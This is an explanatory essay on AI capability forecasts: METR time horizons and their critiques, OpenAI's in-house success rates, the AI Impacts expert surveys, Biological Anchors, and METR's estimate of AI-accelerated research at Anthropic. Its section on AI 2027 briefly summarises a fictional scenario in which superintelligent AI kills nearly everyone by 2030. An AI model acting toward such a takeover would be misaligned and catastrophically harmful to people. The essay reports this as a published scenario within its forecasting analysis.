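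In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted what it would be by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra allowed for the possibility that progress had sped up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

About a month after making the forecast, once METR had measured Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that her prediction already felt "much too conservative" in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. No model had passed 24 hours yet, but she thought ten more months of progress at that speed would surely take one past it. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

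By November the best public models had narrowly passed Cotra's original median. At 27 hours, they were well within the range she had given in January and far short of her revised guess. The revised forecast may be less wrong than it looks, because METR's new tasks differ from the ones she had in mind and companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Still, she had called the 12-hour estimate too noisy to take literally, and her original forecast has so far been more accurate than the revised one.

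Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful as tasks get longer. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to split, and work that would take one person years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If agents can reliably do two-week tasks, and other agents can divide up the work and keep records, they might make steady progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra expected this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need, which for very large projects would grow much more slowly than one person's working time.

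METR already excludes the simplest version of this problem. Under its rules, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a single thousand-hour task, because people could solve them separately.

### Tidy tasks and hired testers

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is the most thorough critique of the measure. Witkin thinks it is hard to say what the chart shows of substance. He objects first that the tasks are unrealistic. Much of his evidence comes from Kwa and colleagues, who listed systematic differences between their tasks and ordinary work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. No task involves cooperating or competing with anyone else. Few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake.

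METR accepts most of this. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when it was scored automatically. A program can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to maintain. METR therefore rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI do a professional's daily job. It is still unclear whether AI is improving as quickly on messy work as on tidy tasks, and results on tidy tasks alone can't settle the question.

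Witkin's other main objection is that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. METR says most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which suggests that they were competent but not that the sample was large or typical.

It isn't obvious whether the resulting error makes the horizons too long or too short. METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, and METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert who knew it. That would make the horizons too long. But METR averages only the successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

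Errors of this kind have little effect on the estimated growth rate. If every task takes half as long as METR believes, every model's horizon is half as long and the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But the estimate could be biased if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and the horizons of recent models would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

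The chart also covers mostly software tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model with a one-day horizon in software could have a horizon of only minutes in another job.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most paid work, so a reader who remembers only the headline number will overestimate what an employer could safely delegate. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% reliability are very similar, and it expects the same at higher levels. This holds for METR's tasks, but evidence from inside AI companies, discussed below, gives some reason to doubt that it holds for ordinary work.

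### Tasks that need judgement

Kinniment and colleagues tried to move beyond tidy tasks by adding open-ended ones relevant to AI research. On the coding and optimisation tasks, which have measurable results, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, but did worse on tasks where success depended on judgement.

One task was to design a new AI evaluation. METR's researchers scored the models' designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

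Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful. The most likely explanation is that the bar was a minimum standard of competence, and researchers want more than that before they will spend weeks building someone else's test.

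Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A coding task produces a pass or fail in seconds, but an expert has to read each proposed evaluation, and experts disagree. The lack of quick, clear scores also makes it harder to train models for this work.

### Work inside AI companies

AI companies can watch what happens when their own staff give agents real work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported estimated success rates on tasks that its researchers had delegated, grouped by how long a person would need:

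| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, and they rose more on longer tasks. But these agents still failed more than half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks, only weeks before METR reported a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public models.

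Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write software for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks between August and October. Some of the lowest success rates were for writing software, although programming is the field in which AI has improved fastest on benchmarks.

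OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers who have learned what agents are good at will stop giving them tasks they can't do, and success rates will rise even if the model stays the same. Researchers may also hand over harder work as their trust grows, which holds success rates down while the model improves.

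Success also does not always mean that the agent worked alone. In OpenAI's first report of this kind, published in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI changed its method before the November report, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

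### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses this data to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the horizon at 80% success at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which published one similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He calculates that horizons based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same comparison, the forecast scenario *AI 2027* was too high by a factor of more than 100.

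Multiplying back gives benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. Naam estimated both from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the index doubles the 80% horizon. METR didn't measure either one. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That comparison is unfair in the other direction, because it sets an older model from one company against newer models from another, but it shows how much of the 33-fold gap depends on the rule of thumb.

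METR and OpenAI also count human time differently. METR's testers have never seen the project before, while the hours in OpenAI's data are for work at a company whose researchers know their own code. Naam estimates that this makes up to a tenfold difference and points out that it can't explain the whole 33-fold gap. A tenfold difference would still explain most of the gap, leaving a factor of about three.

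Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. This adjustment is reasonable, and its effect can be large. If one task in ten were impossible for reasons unrelated to the model, Opus 4.5 would have to succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On the earlier curve, its 80% horizon would fall by more than two-thirds, from 27 minutes to 8, while its 50% horizon would fall by about a third, from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 3 hours 17. An 80% horizon in a real workplace therefore depends heavily on how common bad requests and broken tools are, which nobody knows exactly.

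Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. At 80% success, he finds, OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A rough check is possible from the success rates in the table above. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range, and draw METR's kind of curve through them:

| OpenAI's in-house horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
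|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted the data first. These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since each curve rests on only two points and the 80% figures are far below the shortest task in either group. Even so, the 80% horizon hardly moved, which supports Naam in one respect and contradicts METR's expectation that horizons at different success rates grow together.

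At 50% success, OpenAI's in-house results are closer to the benchmark's. The in-house horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the doubling every 3.6 months that METR measured, but faster than the old trend of every seven months. METR's 27-hour horizon is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, little more than the tenfold difference that familiarity with the work might produce. Both calculations use the same company's data. Agents became much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but only slightly better at finishing short ones nearly every time.

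An AI with a low success rate can still be useful if its failures do little harm. When OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers to choose between its latest internal model and the help of a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model, 27 chose the latest model.

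## Surveys of when AI will match people at most tasks

Time horizons show what AI can do now, mostly in software. Estimating when machines will match people at work in general takes judgement, and the usual method is to survey many AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts has done this four times since 2016. In its latest survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2042. When asked about every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098. Surveys like this are a poor source of dates, but they are useful for seeing how uncertain experts are.

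### Four surveys in eight years

AI Impacts sends its surveys to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It drew from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and from six venues in 2023 and 2024, which is why the number of replies rose.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even odds for every task | Years away | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
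| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 21 months after the researchers answered the survey. When they answered, the first reasoning models had been out for three months and no AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and later removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report on the survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

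The task question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The dates they give therefore leave out the effect of a war and, on a natural reading, of a law that halts research.

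### From answers to a single curve

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. Some respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each. Others see three numbers of years and give a probability for each. Either way, a respondent supplies three points on a curve showing the probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will have arrived by a given year.

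*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts fit a smooth probability distribution to each person's three points, then combine everyone's distributions into one. Both steps involve judgement, because several kinds of curve can fit three points and there is more than one way to combine the distributions. AI Impacts has used gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for waiting times, and has averaged people's probabilities for each year.

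A small example shows what the averaging does. Suppose three researchers expect even odds after 10, 20 and 200 years, and each thinks the chance is the same in every year that HLMI hasn't yet arrived. If m is the number of years to even odds, the chance that HLMI has arrived after t years is:

1 − 2^(−t/m)

| Years from now | Researcher with m = 10 | Researcher with m = 20 | Researcher with m = 200 | Average |
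|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 3% | 28% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 7% | 44% |
| 50 | 97% | 82% | 16% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 97% | 29% | 75% |

The average of the three researchers' probability curves reaches 50% after about 25 years. The middle researcher's own curve reaches 50% after 20 years, and the plain average of the three 50% dates is 77 years. Averaging the curves limits how much one extreme answer can shift the 50% date, but it doesn't limit the effect on the early and late parts of the curve. The averaged curve takes almost 350 years to reach 90%, although two of the three researchers put the chance above 90% within 70 years. In the early years, most of the combined probability comes from the researcher who expects high-level machine intelligence soonest.

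### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also asks about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Again, the survey asks respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do everything a nurse or a judge does, apart from whatever requires a human being as such. Occupations should therefore become automatable no later than HLMI arrives, or very soon afterwards. The answers don't fit this at all. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these dates from the 2023 survey:

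| | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

At 50% probability, the task and occupation dates are 69 years apart. Counting from 2023, the occupation date is 3.5 times as far away as the task date at 10% probability and 3.9 times as far away at 50%. The ratio is also surprisingly stable across surveys: at 50%, it was 3.8 in 2022 and 4.1 in 2024. The gap shrank from about a century to 56 years between those two surveys, but only because both dates moved closer, not because the researchers' answers became more consistent.

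Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but consider it a framing effect to the extent that the two questions describe the same event. AI Impacts gives most questions to a random share of respondents, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests and benchmarks, while "every occupation" makes them think of whichever job seems hardest to automate. Some may also consider licences, unions and customers, even though the question excludes such factors.

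In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asked whether respondents really expect machines to do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations while still being unable to do some jobs. It seems unlikely that many do. Few probably had a settled view before they were asked.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole field for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They attribute the later date for occupations to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain much of the difference, but the survey question wasn't about deployment. They also find that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which people then checked and revised.

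### Why the date moved by 13 years

The task date moved from about 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. (AI Impacts first calculated 2059 from the 2022 survey, but later papers use 2060.) The occupation date moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the fourteen months between the two surveys.

Some of the change could come from asking different people, since AI Impacts had added four venues. But that can't explain the results of the next survey, which drew on the same six venues and found dates another 5 and 18 years earlier. The wording also hardly changed, so any bias it creates should be similar each time. This makes the direction of movement more trustworthy than the dates themselves.

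If respondents learn nothing new except that HLMI hasn't arrived yet, their even-odds date should move later. The 2023 curve gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If it hasn't arrived by 2027, the new even-odds date is when the old curve reaches 55% (the 10% that has passed plus half of the remaining 90%), which is somewhat after 2047. An earlier date therefore means that something surprised the respondents enough to outweigh this drift.

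Survey forecasts have changed three times since 2016, each time to an earlier date. People who learn from their errors shouldn't be surprised in the same direction every time, and forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. But three changes are too few to show that the next will go the same way.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for human-level AI fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. This differs from the pattern Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, where predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when they are made.

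### How to read the spread

Most news reports on the 2023 survey that mention a date give 2047. The 10% date may matter more to a government. Researchers saw a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, only four years after they answered, and a 50% chance that it would arrive after 2047. A plan that works only if HLMI arrives around 2047 leaves out most of the range of dates they considered possible.

A combined curve also mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. A 10% chance by 2027 could mean that everyone thinks it unlikely but possible, or that one researcher in ten is certain and the rest rule it out. New evidence about AI should change most people's forecasts in the first case, while in the second it makes sense to ask the few who are certain what they know or assume that the others don't. The individual answers, which AI Impacts plots as thin lines behind the average,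 vary a great deal.

The mean and standard deviation summarize answers like these poorly, because very late dates raise both and nobody can pick a date in the past to balance those dates out. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents could choose any year up to 5000 for even odds. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 and the standard deviation was 153 years. These figures also leave out people who ticked "never". Only 4% did so for even odds, but 16.5% did for a 90% chance, so the survey's 90% date is earlier than it would be if they were counted. The range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, reported with the share of "never" answers, would be much more informative.

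### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom sent their questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard than AI Impacts uses. The dates are medians:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
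| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Three of the four groups gave a 50% chance by dates between 2048 and 2050, but the overall figure is 2040. People at the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work) had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the answers. They had chosen to attend a meeting about building such machines. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, by contrast, 41% of voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% chose "never".

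AI Impacts has tried much harder to avoid this problem. According to its *FAQ*, it writes to every author it can reach, pays respondents about $50 and describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It also looked up details of many people who didn't reply to the 2023 survey. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer, and those who did expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier. A 10% response rate is low, but about what earlier research would predict for a survey with 20,000 invitations.

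The more serious gap is probably at the leading AI companies. They now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey, so the survey likely misses many of the people who have seen the strongest models. But those people may have financial and social reasons to expect success, so including them would not necessarily make the survey more accurate.

### Other groups and other definitions

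Groups outside AI Impacts' sample have mostly given earlier dates, but they have also mostly answered questions that set a lower bar for AI. The median answer in the AI Digest survey was 2030, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey's standard as beating humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. Sarma and colleagues found that Metaculus users once expected AGI in about 50 years, but by 2025 expected it in about five. Some leaders of AI companies put AGI one to four years away.

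In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and is weak evidence about researchers in general, but AGI is clearly too loosely defined to forecast if a fifth of respondents think it already exists.

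| Group | Asked | What AI must do | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Authors at six AI venues | December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| AI Digest forecasters | around the start of 2025 | Every cognitive task, better | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | Pass a set of tests for AGI | about 2030 |
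| Some AI company leaders | by early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | 2027 to 2030 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a trained person | 2029 to 2031 |

Differing definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, at the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel avoids some of the confusion over definitions by asking about narrower events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when panellists, in spring 2026, expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Although the groups had the same background information, the median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

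LEAP's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of work hours in the United States in 2030, while the public expected 10%. The median expert thought that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity or the car. Murphy and colleagues also described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. AI is little more than a helpful assistant in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own.

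LEAP asked experts what share of its panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The results, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, were first published as the chances experts gave each scenario. *Introducing LEAP* records the correction, which followed criticism from the blogger titotal. The 23% is a forecast of a future vote and can't be read as a probability of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would an expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone agrees on it.

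### What the surveys are worth

Nobody has a track record on this question, because HLMI has not arrived and most of the predicted dates have not passed. The few old forecasts that can be checked are not encouraging. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists on when machines would reach adult human intelligence, and 17% chose 20 years, which proved too early. Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't identify the best long-range forecasters either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI soon predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it late.

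Some shorter-term forecasts from AI Impacts can be checked soon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI will build a payment-processing website from scratch, download and fine-tune a language model by itself, and write a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a popular musician. AI agents that can complete a day's software work have probably done the first two already. Even if AI succeeds at all such tasks, that won't show how long the hardest remaining work will take.

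Critics think this uncertainty makes the surveys nearly useless, or worse. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* called the 2023 survey speculative and possibly biased towards alarm. That article was mainly about the risk of human extinction, where wording can affect answers even more than it does for dates. In a separate study, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies that, as far as she knows, this effect has appeared only once, and that it is hard to see why someone who means one in a million would write 5%.

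Grace accepts much of the general criticism. She describes experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable, and notes that people who disagree this much must be fairly inaccurate on average. She defends the surveys on the grounds that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to regulate AI now, or to leave it for ten years, already depends on a view of how fast AI will progress. The guesses of thousands of researchers can at least be inspected, and they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

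This defence is convincing but limited. The surveys give a government good reason to reject any plan that depends on HLMI arriving by 2030 or being at least 30 years away, but not to prefer 2042 to 2035 or 2060. If a law took effect on a date chosen from the survey, that date would depend on how a question was worded.

Surveys, forecasting sites and calculations based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues regard this agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one of them. The methods are less independent than that suggests, since the forecasters all watched the same models come out and many read each other's forecasts. The shift is still some evidence for earlier dates, because they were reacting to real progress.

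Their main advice, whichever date is right, is that officials should plan for several possible futures and decide in advance which observations would make them change course. They compare AGI to a military crisis over Taiwan, which governments prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. One suggested trigger is an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours, which is still less than one working week. Another trigger is the automation of more than half of AI research, which outsiders can't measure without the companies' help.

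## Forecasts calculated from computing power and from AI's help with research

Some forecasters calculate when human-level AI will arrive from things they can already measure, such as how much companies spend on chips, rather than surveying researchers. The best-known calculation, from 2020, put human-level AI in the 2050s, largely because one input was far too low. Later forecasts added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research on AI. In November 2026 METR concluded that this had probably begun at Anthropic, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

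### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is known as Biological Anchors. She wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, and when a developer would be able to afford that much. What a developer can afford is a product of three quantities:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying spending by operations per dollar gives the training compute a developer can buy. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation a given level of performance requires than it did in the starting year. If researchers find a way to get the same performance from a third of the computation, effective compute triples with no additional chips.

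Nobody knew how much a human-level AI would need, so Cotra made several guesses from biology and gave each a weight. Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain. The most demanding started from all the computation involved in evolving one. The forecast is the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement:

years to wait = log₁₀(requirement ÷ effective compute today) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

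Suppose the requirement is 10³² FLOP and the largest training run today uses 10²⁴, a gap of eight orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year (about 3.2 times), the gap closes in 16 years. If it grows tenfold a year, the gap closes in 8.

Faster growth also reduces how much an error in the estimated requirement changes the forecast date. If the true requirement is 100 times higher than estimated, the date is four years later at the slower rate and two years later at the faster one.

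### The input that was too low

Cotra's median date was about 2053. In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander examines why that date now looks about twenty years too late. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of this kind of model with Epoch AI's data and projections.

Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She didn't account for developers running their chips for longer on each model. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she assumed would grow by about 30% a year. Crox's figure is 200%, which means efficiency triples every year.

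The table shows how long it would take to close a gap of eight orders of magnitude at different rates of algorithmic progress. In every case, training compute grows 3.6 times a year, the rate in Crox's comparison.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra) | 4.7 times | 11.9 |
| 1.7 times (the study she started from) | 6.0 times | 10.2 |
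| 3 times (Crox, from Epoch AI's data) | 10.8 times | 7.7 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 21.6 times | 6.0 |

The study in the second row, by Hernandez and Brown, measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for two reasons. She reasoned that researchers can't work directly on improving a human-level AI that doesn't exist yet, as they can with performance on a narrow, well-defined test, and that such an AI might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her assumed 30% a year means the requirement halves about every 32 months, twice as long as in the study.

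Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had also warned in the forecast itself that she had done very little research on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

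Alexander is generous about the rest of the model, mostly with good reason, since the growth of computing has driven AI forward much as Cotra assumed. But nobody can test her estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI until someone builds it. These estimates were always the more speculative half of the calculation, and Alexander judges them partly by how far AI still feels from human level, which is weak support.

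Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### AI 2027

The feedback that Davidson added is central to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and two others published in April 2025. It describes a fictional leading AI company month by month. In early 2026, the company's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI assistants. By spring 2027, its AI surpasses the best human programmers, and by the end of that year it is superintelligent. In the worse of the two endings, AI has killed nearly everyone by 2030.

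The forecasters estimated when superhuman programming would arrive by extending the trend in time horizons. They allowed for a doubling time of about four months, as in 2024 and 2025, and for AI to speed up research before it became superhuman at programming. They also allowed for each doubling to take less time than the one before. There is a reasonable case for doublings getting faster, because somebody who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.

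The last assumption has a powerful effect. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, then take 26 months instead of 40. The doubling times also add up to a finite total, however many there are:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Under this formula the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one week. The date depends almost entirely on the assumed shrinkage, and a few years of noisy measurements aren't enough to tell whether the true figure is 10%, 5% or zero.

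Critics have also questioned whether the trend measures the right thing. An AI that can finish a year-long, well-specified programming project may still be unable to choose which research to do, and agents' performance may fall further below their benchmark results as the work gets messier. OpenAI's in-house success rates partly support this worry.

Cost is another obstacle. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. The increase was cheap because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. Another millionfold increase would multiply the cost by about a million, so developers can't scale it up that much again.

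Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts later, and they disagree with each other. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that he mostly defers to their newer forecasts and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. This is partly because Kokotajlo's dates depend on a long argument, which Alexander says he can't entirely follow, that a shortage of computing power won't hold back progress in algorithms. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034.

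*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a revised version of the model. It defends calculating forecasts by pointing to the weaknesses of expert surveys, and adds that most experts seem to have thought little about the question. These criticisms are fair, but a calculation still depends on guesses. Because the guesses are stated as inputs, other people can find and dispute them.

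The scenario's record so far is mixed. By Naam's comparison, agents inside AI companies can reliably do only much shorter tasks than it predicted. Revenue is well ahead of its forecast. A forecast with so many parts can be too fast on some and too slow on others, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the other parts.

### How the feedback could grow or fade

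The research group Forethought models what might happen once AI can do all the work of AI research. Better AI supplies more and better researchers, which speeds up the next improvement. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Because these effects oppose each other, AI that helps with research doesn't necessarily lead to explosive growth in AI capabilities.

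When AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work each advance requires. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 75% as long, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling takes three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

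The need for experiments further complicates these forecasts. Researchers usually have to train a model to test a new idea, which takes chips. Adding AI researchers doesn't add chips, so at some point the AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026 the public had little evidence about how much AI was helping with AI research, except what AI companies chose to report. On 5 November METR published the results of an investigation of Anthropic that ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it.

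Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of data. Zvi's list of it includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, headcount, spending on AI agents and records of how fast algorithms had improved. In a small number of cases, Anthropic held back information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason.

The main public evidence is a series of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered non-public evidence, and judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

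This result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

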